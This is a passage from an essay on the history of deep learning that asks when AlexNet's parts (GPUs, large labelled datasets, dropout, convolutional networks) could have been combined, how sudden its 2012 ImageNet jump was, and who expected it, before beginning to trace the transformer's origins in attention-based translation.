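The strongest version of this view is that no budget could have trained a deep network before these methods. That is true of fully connected sigmoid networks but probably not of convolutional ones. The evidence from 2012 supports a narrower claim, that a network of AlexNet's general type needed dropout, then only months old, to beat the hand-designed methods. A detail that needs adjusting can hold back a whole system as much as a missing part can, as Widrow and Hoff found with their threshold.

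Limited computing power may also have delayed new training methods by making them slow to test. Dropout does not seem to have needed ImageNet, since Hinton's group first tried it on a 1990s collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. But they trained each network for 3,000 passes through the digits, which would have taken more than four years for even the smallest network on a 1990s workstation running 10 million operations a second. A shorter run might have shown some benefit, but few people would have tried one for an idea that involved switching off half the network.

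## Could the parts have been joined earlier?

Several research groups combined some of AlexNet's parts before the Toronto group did, and one combined nearly all of them. Their results show how much the combination helped in a given year.

### Graphics cards before CUDA

In 2005 graphics cards could only draw, so Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a neural network on one by expressing the network's arithmetic as drawing operations. The card built scenes from triangles and ran a short program, called a pixel shader, to work out the colour of each pixel. The researchers stored the network's weights as images. To compute a table of numbers, they had the card draw a rectangle of the same size, using a shader that calculated one number for each pixel in place of a colour.

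Sums were hard to compute this way because a neuron adds up hundreds of products, and a shader working on one pixel has no access to the results at the next. The researchers had to compute each sum over several rounds of drawing, with each round leaving fewer terms to add. The whole training procedure used about twenty different shaders.

They put up with this because specialised machine-learning chips had gone badly for them: the chips were expensive, had poor software and were out of date within a few years. LeCun gave a similar explanation of what happened at Bell Labs. A games card cost $200 to $500. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons trained 3.3 times as fast on an Nvidia card as it did with ordinary code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. However, Intel's own mathematical library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so much of the card's advantage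 came from the slowness of the ordinary code. A card from ATI reached 7.0 times, but it kept only 24 bits of each number, so many small weight changes were lost in rounding and the trained network made about twice as many errors.

A year later Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, moved convolutional networks onto a graphics card. They copied each patch that a filter would cover into a row of one large table, so that a whole layer could be filtered by multiplying two tables once. Their GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as their starting code. The same method on an ordinary processor ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, so the card added only about a third more speed. According to a summary by OpenGenus, a programming site, the tasks were MNIST and a set of 94 keyboard characters, with test errors under 1.2%.

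Backpropagation, convolution and a GPU were therefore working together six years before AlexNet. The result was a character reader that trained somewhat faster.

### Graphics cards after CUDA

Nvidia released the first version of CUDA in 2007, and the speed-ups from graphics processors soon grew from about four times to as much as seventy. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) worked with deep belief networks, which Hinton's group had trained layer by layer without labels. The published examples they found had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, and they wanted to train networks with 100 million. On a GTX 280, which has 240 small cores, their program ran 12 to 72 times as fast as on a dual-core processor, with the greatest advantage for the largest networks. The time needed to train a network of 100 million weights fell from several weeks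 to about a day.

By 2009, a single graphics card could already train a network of AlexNet's size. But Raina and colleagues trained on unlabelled patches cut from photographs and judged the results by speed. They used the new computing power for pre-training, as most people who believed in deep networks would have done that year.

Scherer, Schulz and Behnke, in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, used CUDA to train convolutional networks about a hundred times as fast as on ordinary processors. They said this made it possible to apply the networks to high-resolution natural images.

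Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland challenged the belief that deep networks needed pre-training. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether plain backpropagation failed in deep networks or only needed more time. They built fully connected networks with two to nine hidden layers and trained them on labelled images alone. Before each pass through the data, they rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 digits again, so the same image rarely appeared twice. The best network, with five hidden layers and 12 million weights, misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method, which used pre-training.

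That run took 114.5 hours on one GTX 280. The card was 40 times as fast as the group's processor, which would have taken about six months. In the 1990s, when LeCun's group first tested networks on these digits, processor cores were at least 20 times slower still, so the same run would have taken ten years or more.

The paper concludes that "ongoing hardware progress may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but the group's settings make that less certain. The group drew its starting weights from the range ±0.05. For its network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, this is close to the range given by Glorot and Bengio's formula from the same year. The network also used tanh neurons instead of sigmoid ones. A GPU and enough training time were therefore sufficient for a deep network only if its neurons and starting weights were suitable, and in many earlier networks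 they were not.

In January 2011 the group turned to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) used two newer graphics cards, the GTX 480 and the GTX 580. AlexNet later ran on GTX 580s. For their largest networks, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a graphics card and more than 35 hours on a CPU.

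Their tests on CIFAR-10, the small photographs on which Krizhevsky also practised, suggest that they were now held back more by a lack of varied examples than by the size of the network. They had only 50,000 photographs to learn from. Shifting the pictures at random by up to 5%, which supplied more varied examples, cut the error from 28.87% to 20.26%. Widening the network from 100 to 300 maps per layer lowered it only to 19.51%. At 400 maps the error was 19.54%, although each pass took 64% longer. The paper claims that such networks seemed to be the best image recognisers of their kind "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size". The first ImageNet contest had supplied such a dataset a few months earlier.

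A year later, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained several networks on differently processed copies of the same pictures and averaged their answers. On German traffic signs, 25 networks together misread 68 of 12,569 test pictures. A single network trained on 938,679 examples of handwritten Chinese characters chose among 3,755 possible characters with an error rate of 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. The researchers estimated that training this network without a GPU would have taken more than a year.

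| Work | Type of network | Task | Hardware | Speed-up over a processor | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | convolutional | digits; 94 characters | a graphics card before CUDA | 3.1 to 4.1 | under 1.2% |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | deep belief, no labels | patches of photographs | GTX 280 | 12 to 72 | measured speed |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | plain, fully connected | digits | GTX 280 | 40 | 0.35% |
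| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | convolutional | digits; toys; CIFAR-10 | GTX 480 and 580 | 10 to 60 | 0.35%; 2.53%; 19.51% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2012 | convolutional, averaged except for Chinese | digits; traffic signs; Chinese characters; CIFAR-10 | up to four GPUs | 50 to 100 | 0.23%; 0.54%; 6.5%; 11.21% |

The networks in the last row had six to ten layers, tanh neurons and neither dropout nor pre-training. Single networks averaged 15.9% error on CIFAR-10, close to the 15.6% that Toronto reached with dropout a few months later. The Swiss group used shifted, scaled and rotated copies of the training images to prevent overfitting, so altered copies could provide much of the benefit of dropout, at least on small photographs.

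### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

Schmidhuber has argued for years that his group made the breakthrough before Toronto did. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he calls his group's result in a 2011 traffic-sign contest in San Jose the first superhuman visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition. The organisers reported that people misread 1.19% of the signs, about twice the network's rate. He counts eight international contests that his team had won since 2009, including two in 2012, one on finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue and one on tracing the outlines of neurons. He describes the ImageNet winner as a variant of his group's type of network.

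AlexNet and the Swiss group's earlier network were both convolutional, used max-pooling, ran on GPUs and learned from labels by plain backpropagation. Both groups also averaged the predictions of several networks. If the breakthrough was showing that this combination could beat every rival method on a public test, the Swiss group has the better claim to it, because it did so more than a year earlier.

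The Chinese set had more than three quarters as many training examples as the ImageNet contest and almost four times as many categories, so the usual answer, that these contests were small and persuaded few people, is partly wrong about size. The group did not lack computing power. Training 35 networks on digits at almost 14 hours each took about 490 hours of GPU time, nearly twice as much as training one AlexNet.

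The pictures, however, were much simpler. Each Chinese character filled a grid of 48 by 48 grey pixels, or 2,304 numbers, while AlexNet's input had 150,528. The traffic-sign pictures came with the sign's position already marked, so a network never had to find it. By the layer sizes in the paper, each sign network had about 1.5 million weights, one fortieth of AlexNet's. Schmidhuber largely concedes that these tasks were easier when he writes that networks could by then rival people in "important limited visual domains".

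He also concedes that his group's networks were "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", because other people had already worked on convolutional networks, max-pooling and GPU versions of them. AlexNet would not be a breakthrough by that standard either.

The argument about persuasion is stronger. Malik had told Hinton that neural networks would have to win on the vision field's own datasets, and traffic signs and Chinese characters were not among them. None of the three papers reports a test on ImageNet. The Swiss group showed that the parts worked together, but not on the problem that mattered to the people who needed convincing. A claim to have caused the change in the field therefore has to rest on the 2012 contest.

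Whoever deserves the credit, the dispute helps show how early the parts could have been joined. By January 2011 a group other than Toronto's had working code for deep convolutional networks, the same model of graphics card as Toronto and a method of preventing overfitting. It had also published the opinion that only a large labelled dataset was lacking. The group could probably have entered the ImageNet contest that year.

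### Speech as a second case

Deep networks on GPUs succeeded in speech recognition without ImageNet. Hinton's students succeeded with them in 2009 and Microsoft researchers in 2011, and by 2012 Google and IBM also had deep networks for speech. The groups were not fully independent, since Hinton was urging other researchers to buy Nvidia cards, but they had different datasets and commercial reasons for trying.

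Comparing the speech results with the Swiss results helps to separate the possible causes. The Toronto speech network of 2009 was fully connected and relied on pre-training, while the Swiss networks of 2011 were convolutional and did not use it. Both had several layers and were trained by backpropagation on a GPU. Of these shared features, only the GPU was new, so it is the most likely reason that two different approaches started to work within a few years of each other in two different fields.

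In digit recognition, as in speech, labelled examples already existed, and deep networks took the lead soon after CUDA was released. With photographs, they did so only once there was a large labelled collection. Disbelief alone would not obviously explain why the change followed the arrival of programmable chips in one field and of labelled pictures in another.

The evidence from digit recognition is fairly weak, because the plain network of 2010 misclassified only four fewer of the 10,000 test images than its best rival. Microsoft's speech recognition results are stronger evidence, since its error rate on a standard industry benchmark fell by about a third.

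### A 1989 network with later methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit-recognition network that LeCun's group had described in 1989, then improved it step by step with later methods. The original had about 9,760 weights and took three days to train on a Sun workstation, making 23 passes through 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Karpathy's laptop did the same training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast, without using its graphics chip.

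Andrej Karpathy could not exactly repeat the 1989 experiment on handwritten digits, because the original images seem to be lost. He instead shrank MNIST digits to the old size and randomly drew as many as the original experiment had used. The 1989 network had made 102 errors on 2,007 test images, and his copy made 82 on the same number.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| LeCun's group, 1989 | 102 |
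| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| A loss suited to choosing among categories | 87 |
| The same, with a newer update rule (AdamW) | 72 |
| The same, with images shifted by up to one pixel and 60 passes | 43 |
| The same, with dropout, ReLU neurons and 80 passes | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy with about seven times as many images | 54 |
| All the newer methods and the extra images | 24 |

The newer methods cut errors by about 60% with no new data and a network of the same size. Swapping tanh for ReLU in the original network made little difference, so Karpathy credits most of the last improvement to dropout. The newer methods needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 machine.

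Karpathy needed only 80 passes with dropout, compared with 3,000 in Toronto's test on digits. A researcher in 1989 who had thought of dropout could have seen a benefit in less than two weeks, although dropout, ReLU and the extra passes together saved only 11 errors. For dropout at least, a lack of ideas seems to have mattered more than a lack of computing power.

The experiment also includes the four runs needed to show whether two parts are complementary. The newer methods alone removed 50 errors, the extra data alone removed 28, and the two together removed 58, well short of the sum of 78. Methods and data were partly substitutes in these tests, probably because both reduced the same overfitting. But dropout and large layers seem to have been complementary in Toronto's much larger forerunner of AlexNet.

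The extra data also required much more computation. Karpathy trained on 50,000 images for 100 passes, which is 5 million presentations, compared with about 168,000 in the original run. On the Sun workstation, the improvement "from data alone" would therefore have taken about three months, so LeCun's group would have struggled to use the extra labelled digits even if they had been free.

Karpathy found that further methods brought little, and he thought more progress would require a larger network. If he were sent back to 1989, he writes, he would soon be unable to improve the system "without a bigger computer". Some of the methods he left out, such as those that keep very deep networks stable, only matter in larger models.

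These results come from one tiny task and a reconstructed dataset. The 1989 result and the copy differ by 20 errors, which is more than the effect of some of the steps. Karpathy also judged each change by the test images, which tends to make the final result look better than it is. He already knew which methods would work, whereas a researcher in 1989 would have had to look for them among many that did not.

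### How long AlexNet would have taken

Working out when computing power stopped being a limit requires an estimate of AlexNet's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Each weight in a convolutional layer is multiplied once at every position in the layer's output map. The maps are 55 by 55 in the first layer, 27 by 27 in the second and 13 by 13 in the next three.

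| Layers | Weights | Positions | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,848 | 3,025 | 105 million |
| 2 | 307,200 | 729 | 224 million |
| 3 to 5 | 1,990,656 | 169 | 336 million |
| 6 to 8 | 58,621,952 | 1 | 59 million |

The total is about 724 million. Every multiplication comes with an addition, which doubles it. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a picture takes three times as much as only classifying it. With 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes, the training compute is

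724 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, gives the same figure. Over five and a half days, the two cards together therefore averaged about a trillion operations a second, half of what LeCun's round figure of a trillion for each GPU would allow.

Dividing the same total by an older machine's speed gives the time one training run would have taken on it. Where possible, the speeds below come from neural networks that people actually trained, since advertised speeds are much higher.

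| Machine | Source of the speed | Time for one AlexNet run |
|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | LeCun's digit network: 168,000 presentations in three days | about 60,000 years |
| Typical 1990s workstation | LeCun's figure of 10 million operations a second | about 1,500 years |
| Processor core, 1998 | 20 times slower than a 2010 core, which was 60 times slower than a GTX 480 or 580 | at least 36 years |
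| Graphics card, 2006 | 3.1 to 4.1 times a Pentium 4 | about 9 to 11 years |
| Two GTX 285 cards, 2009 | 2 to 3 times slower than a GTX 480 | about 11 to 17 days |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | the actual run | 5 to 6 days |

A good machine of 1998 probably falls between the two estimates for the 1990s. The lower one is certainly too low. By the figures of Steinkraus and colleagues, a Pentium 4 in 2005 did about 420 million operations a second on ordinary neural network code. At that speed it would also have needed about 36 years to train AlexNet, and no 1998 machine was that fast. The higher estimate, 1,500 years, is less than half the 3,300 that the machines' rated speeds imply, because AlexNet's cards did not run at full speed.

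The 2006 row assumes that the Microsoft team compared its card with a processor like that Pentium 4. The 2009 row treats the GTX 580 as equal to the GTX 480 and assumes that AlexNet would slow down by the same factor as the Swiss group's program, which ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on a GTX 285. None of the rows accounts for memory. AlexNet used about 2 GB on each of its cards. An ordinary card in 2009 had 1 GB, although Raina and colleagues mention cards with up to 4 GB.

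These assumptions are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best, but the gap between 2006 and 2009 is far larger than that. A 2006 card would have taken 9 to 11 years and a 2009 card about three to five weeks, so the later card was roughly 100 to 190 times as fast. Steinkraus and colleagues reported that the latest generation of cards had doubled their speed. Three more doublings would give a factor of eight, and better programming probably accounts for most of the rest. In 2005 their results were well below the speeds the makers advertised, partly because neither Nvidia nor ATI had released the details of how its chips stored data. CUDA and the cards designed with it in mind removed much of that problem.

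Developing the network took more than one training run. Krizhevsky completed the equivalent of about sixty full runs in his year of experiments. Two cards from 2009 would have allowed 21 to 33 in that time, probably enough for someone who already had good code. A 2006 card would not have finished one.

### When the limiting part changed

Usable computing power stopped being the limit on deep networks in general between 2007 and 2009. Before CUDA, no machine that an ordinary laboratory could buy was powerful enough to train a network the size of AlexNet. By 2009 training one would have taken weeks, and the speech and digit results followed immediately. A smaller network could have done something useful in 2006, but nobody had a million labelled photographs to train it on.

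For photographs, data then became the limiting part until ImageNet's images came out in 2009 and 2010. In January 2011, a group with good code got no improvement on CIFAR-10 from a wider network, which shows how the lack of a larger dataset held it back.

The remaining two years are harder to explain. Without dropout, Toronto's predecessor to AlexNet had a top-1 error 1.4 points higher than the 2010 winner's. Averaging five networks cut AlexNet's top-5 errors by about a tenth. If averaging had helped the predecessor as much, five copies of it would have beaten the 2010 winner by about three points. A team could therefore probably have won the 2011 contest with parts that existed in 2010, but only narrowly, and a three-point win might have been seen as ordinary progress. The size of Toronto's lead in 2012 depended on dropout, so a result that surprising could hardly have come much earlier.

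That estimate rests on one forerunner and a rule of thumb about averaging, and experiments could improve it. The Computer History Museum has released AlexNet's source code, so someone could train the network on the 2010 pictures using only the methods of 2010, with the Swiss group's stronger image distortions in place of dropout. An error rate close to AlexNet's 17.0% would suggest that the last two years of delay were a matter of belief and effort, while one near the 2010 winner's 28.2% would suggest that dropout was the missing part.

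A different test is needed to estimate when enough data became available. Researchers could train the same network on 10,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 1.2 million pictures and compare it each time with a Fisher-vector system like Tokyo's. The size at which the network takes the lead would show whether a collection smaller than ImageNet would have been enough to win, and so perhaps whether researchers could have won before 2009. Timing Krizhevsky's code on a surviving GTX 280 would replace the weakest assumption in the calculation above with a measurement. Only the teams' own records or memories could show how many tried a deep network on the contest in 2010 and 2011 and gave up.

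## How sudden the jump was and who expected it

Among teams that trained only on the supplied pictures, the best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points the year after. The table gives each year's best error for these teams, so it lists AlexNet at 16.4% rather than the 15.3% it reached with extra data. The scores up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 score comes from ImageNet's official results.

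| Year | Winner | Best top-5 error | Fall in points | Share of the previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two US universities | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

The winning error fell by far the most percentage points in 2012, but its relative falls in 2014 and 2015 were larger. It fell by about 40% a year on average from 2012 to 2015, so AlexNet's 36% reduction was not unusual compared with those of the following years. Progress seems to have sped up in 2012 and stayed faster, although there is only one earlier year, a slow one, for comparison. Progress slowed later. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the winning error of 2017 as 2.25%, a fall of about 21% a year since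 2015.

A list of winners doesn't show whether neural networks improved suddenly in 2012 or had been improving unnoticed for some time. The Swiss group's work on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, supports steady improvement. The group cut its error by more than 40% in the year after January 2011, though part of the drop came from averaging several networks.

The other result came from a test much closer to the contest. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, reported that in the summer of 2012 Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford had a network sort 14 million pictures into 20,000 categories. It got only 15.8% right, but this was 70% better than the best earlier system. LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition* identifies the pictures as ImageNet's. A large neural network had therefore beaten the older methods on ImageNet pictures some months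 before AlexNet did.

### How many years ahead AlexNet was

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps to judge how likely AI is to make one. As *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the researchers divide the progress from the old record to the new one by the yearly rate of earlier progress, then subtract the years that passed between the two records. They call a result of ten years or more substantial.

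The winning top-5 error rate in the ImageNet competition fell 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2% to 25.8%. AlexNet lowered it another 9.4 points in 2012, to 16.4%. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

How sudden the jump looks depends on how one measures error. Raw error cannot fall along a straight line for long, since at 2.4 points a year it would have reached zero by about 2022. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also points out that cutting error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error, which both count the same improvement as larger when the error is already low.

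| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Progress to 2011 | Progress to 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.282 | 0.258 | 0.164 | 0.024 | 0.094 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of 1/error | 1.826 | 1.955 | 2.608 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| 1/error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years, all short of the ten-year threshold. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events elsewhere that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure. The researchers were looking for jumps, so the list is weak evidence of how common they are.

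The weakness of the AlexNet estimate is that its "earlier rate" comes from a single interval. The contest had only two earlier data points, the minimum the method needs. AI Impacts concedes that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous".

Small changes in the 2010 and 2011 error rates would change this estimate a lot. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between those years, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, so the two winners did not face the same test. If the new categories happened to be easier and accounted for one point of the 2.4-point drop in error, AlexNet would be 5.7 years ahead on raw error instead of 2.9.

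A different baseline changes the figure even more. The best hand-designed entry of 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner on a slightly different list of categories. If hand-designed methods had kept improving at their average rate from 2010 to 2012, which was one percentage point a year, they would have needed another 10 years to reach 16.4%. The same calculation gives 13 years using the logarithm of the error and 17 using its reciprocal. Reasonable choices therefore give anything from 3 to 17 years, and the low end of that range does not prove that the jump was small.

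Comparing the networks with people gives a measure of the jump that doesn't depend on earlier trends. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people, the researchers themselves and their friends, got between 74% and 89% right on the contest's task, with a median of 81%. The 2011 winner, at 74%, matched the weakest of them. AlexNet beat the median in 2012, and by 2015 networks had passed a trained person whose error was 5.1%. Going from the untrained to the trained level took three years, after at least 14 years of work to reach the untrained level, counting from LeCun's 1998 network, which is a debatable starting point.

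### How fast the field changed its methods

Contest teams' methods changed more abruptly than their scores. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that no entries used deep learning in 2010 or 2011, a single model did in 2012, and nearly all submissions did by 2014.

| Year | Teams | Use of deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | none |
| 2011 | 4 | none |
| 2012 | 6 in classification | 1 team, with 2 of the 16 entries |
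| 2013 | 24 | the "vast majority" of entries |
| 2014 | 36 | almost all teams |

*Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports 4 entrants using GPUs in 2012 and 110 in 2014. "Entrants" must mean entries, since only 36 teams took part in 2014, submitting 123 entries between them. The 2012 figure matches the number of entries Toronto submitted, two for naming objects and two for also locating them. Using a GPU did not always mean using a neural network, since the 2011 winner of the locating task had used a GPU to train an older kind of classifier.

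Within a year, many teams could match Toronto's result. Eighteen teams entered the classification task in 2013. Nine beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%, and sixteen beat 25.8%, the best score before AlexNet. Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0% in 2012 to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014, which supports Hinton's memory that Zisserman's group overtook his within about a year. Amsterdam's fell from 29.6% to 14.3% and then 12.1%. The Tokyo team, second in 2012, improved more slowly, to 24.4% and then 18.3%.

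Much of the change came from new people joining the field or replacing others in it, and only part came from researchers changing their minds. More than half of the 24 teams in the 2013 ImageNet competition came from institutions that had not entered before. This also suggests that by late 2012 the parts were easily available to anyone who knew how to combine them and believed the method would work.

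Other tasks changed more slowly. In 2013 the Amsterdam team used hand-designed measurements of colour to win a new contest in finding every object in a picture. It used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores at the end. Across vision research, Hsu writes that almost none of the leading papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. He also reports that veteran researchers who heard Krizhevsky present the result in Florence were not convinced.

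### The people who doubted

Fei-Fei Li's memoir, quoted in Understanding AI, describes several years of discouragement. The mentor who thought she had gone too far in 2007 advised her to grow with her field and not to "leap so far ahead of it". When her team finished ImageNet in 2009, the leading vision conference accepted it as a poster, not a talk. Li thought the winner of the first ImageNet contest was only slightly better than existing work, and the second winner barely improved on the first. She began to wonder whether she had lost her bet on data.

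The Toronto team won with a neural network, a method Li had stopped thinking about. She writes that most people in the field saw it as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Li had a baby at home in California and had planned to miss the conference in Florence, but she flew there after seeing the result.

Li wrote the memoir about a decade later, after the project had succeeded. The organisers' slides from the October 2012 workshop are calmer in tone. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012) lists convolutional networks as the third in a series of promising techniques, after the winning methods of 2010 and 2011. A later slide includes the question "Should we run ILSVRC 2013?" and then covers the budget and the labour of collecting data. The question may have been routine, but it fits Li's account of a project whose future was uncertain. The slides also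 list 107 registrations for the 2012 contest, but only seven teams submitted anything in any of its tasks, so people may well have tried other methods and given up.

Investors also doubted CUDA. The journalist Steven Witt, whom Understanding AI quotes, writes that they reacted with dismay in 2006 because Nvidia was spending billions on a small market in scientific computing. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, but that was the year of the financial crisis, so the fall reflects much more than doubt about CUDA. CUDA downloads are better evidence of doubt, since they peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years while one group after another reported that GPUs trained neural networks tens of times faster.

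*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) calls the use of GPUs for deep learning unanticipated within computer science, and quotes an organiser of the contest who described deep learning's success as an "unexpected outcome". This is true of most computer scientists, but not of Hinton, who was recommending Nvidia cards by 2009, or of the Microsoft team of 2005.

Timothy B. Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI history, took Princeton's introductory AI course in the autumn of 2008 and got the impression from both the lecture and the textbook that neural networks were a backwater. Many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a method that separates categories by the widest possible gap and has a tidier mathematical theory. Lee's account is one student's memory of one course, but *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes a similar account from LeCun, Bengio and Hinton,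 who say that mainstream vision and machine learning researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012.

### The few who bet on deep networks

Hinton, LeCun and Sutskever expected more of neural networks than almost anyone else, but there is little evidence of what they predicted. Neither Hsu nor Understanding AI quotes a written prediction of a contest win from any of the three. Most accounts of what they believed date from after the win.

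Sutskever has the best claim to having expected the jump. According to Hsu, he believed that the performance of neural networks would scale with the amount of data, and saw ImageNet as the chance to show it. Hsu published this in 2025, after Hinton had reviewed the text, so it is a friendly account. Stronger evidence than others' memories of his thinking is that in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to spend a year working on the contest, when no deep network had ever entered it.

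According to Hinton, LeCun had wanted his own group to enter the contest. A month after the result, LeCun told Markoff that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed". He seems to have expected an improvement, but not such a large one, although he may only have been explaining the news to a reporter.

Hinton is the hardest of the believers to credit with foresight. He had thought since 1986 that neural networks would win, and for most of those years the evidence went against him, so his belief gave no indication of when they would. He was also reluctant to work on ImageNet until Sutskever insisted. He made a clear prediction when he told Markoff that the approach "scales beautifully" and needed only to get bigger and faster, but that was in November 2012, after the ImageNet result.

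The closest thing to a written warning was a result in the dropout paper that Hinton's group published in July 2012. The paper described a network that made 7% fewer errors on the 2010 contest's pictures than the best earlier method. A careful reader could have concluded that Toronto might win in the autumn, but probably not that its error would be more than a third lower than the runner-up's. The Swiss group had also written in 2011 that networks like its own needed only a large enough labelled dataset, a conditional prediction that proved correct.

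Even people who followed neural networks closely misjudged where they would succeed. In October 2012 Hinton's students won a contest set by the drug company Merck to predict which molecules would make effective drugs. They entered at the last minute, with relatively little data and no built-in knowledge of how molecules bind to their targets. Anthony Goldbloom, who ran the company hosting the contest, told Markoff that nobody would have expected deep learning to win on such a dataset.

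### Whether the sceptics were right about each part

Each group that doubted a part of AlexNet had evidence for its view. Li's critics doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from millions of pictures, and the results of two contests supported them. Investors doubted that scientists would buy enough GPUs, and CUDA downloads were falling. Vision researchers had watched neural networks fail on large photographs. Reasonable people could therefore miss what would happen when someone combined the large dataset, GPUs and neural networks. A commenter on the Understanding AI history argued that AlexNet's parts worked only in combination. He was wrong about the parts, but his argument describes quite well what each group of doubters could see.

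The contests that the Swiss group won in 2011 are the main evidence against this defence, because convolutional networks running on GPUs publicly beat every rival method there. After that, sceptics could no longer say that the combination was untested. Hsu explains the lack of reaction by the size of the datasets, but that objection lost most of its force in the summer of 2012, when the Google and Stanford network and the network in Toronto's dropout paper both beat older methods on ImageNet pictures. The defence is sound for 2007, weaker for 2011, and hard to maintain for August 2012, although sceptics then had only a few weeks to change their minds before the breakthrough.

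The defence does not cover scepticism about neural networks in general. Another commenter on the same history, with more than 30 years in AI based on logic and explicit rules, admits he never thought neural networks could do more than recognise characters. Their success in speech recognition had already disproved that in 2009.

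## Whether the transformer fits the same description

The transformer, the network design behind current language models, began as a translation system. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described it less than five years after AlexNet's win. Whether it also combined older parts depends on what earlier translation systems contained.

### Translation before 2017

The neural translators of 2014 joined two recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word:

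hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the list of numbers representing word t, and hₜ₋₁ is the summary of the words before it. One network, the encoder, processed the original sentence into a summary, and another, the decoder, produced the translation from that summary. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the best-known type of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), in 1997 to address the vanishing gradient problem.

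Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the encoder's summary of a sentence was a bottleneck, because it had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. They kept the encoder's state at every word instead of only the last. In their method, called attention, a small network scored every original word for relevance before the decoder wrote each new word, and the decoder received an average of the encoder's states weighted by those scores.

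"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" compared translation models with and without attention, each trained for about five days on the same English and French sentences. It scored them with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. Attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. The model without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the model with attention coped with sentences of 50 words or more. Both scored below Moses, a standard program that translated with tables of phrases and scored 33.30.

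For English-to-German translation, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reported that attention added 2.8 points, twice the 1.4 points from dropout. Attention was therefore a working part by 2015, but almost everyone added it to a recurrent network.

### Attention on three words

The transformer also applies attention within a single sentence, so that each word can draw on the others. For every word, the network multiplies the word's numbers by three tables of learned weights to make three new lists. The query describes what information the word needs, the key describes what kind of information the word holds, and the value is the information itself. The formula is

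Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and dₖ is the number of entries in each query. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

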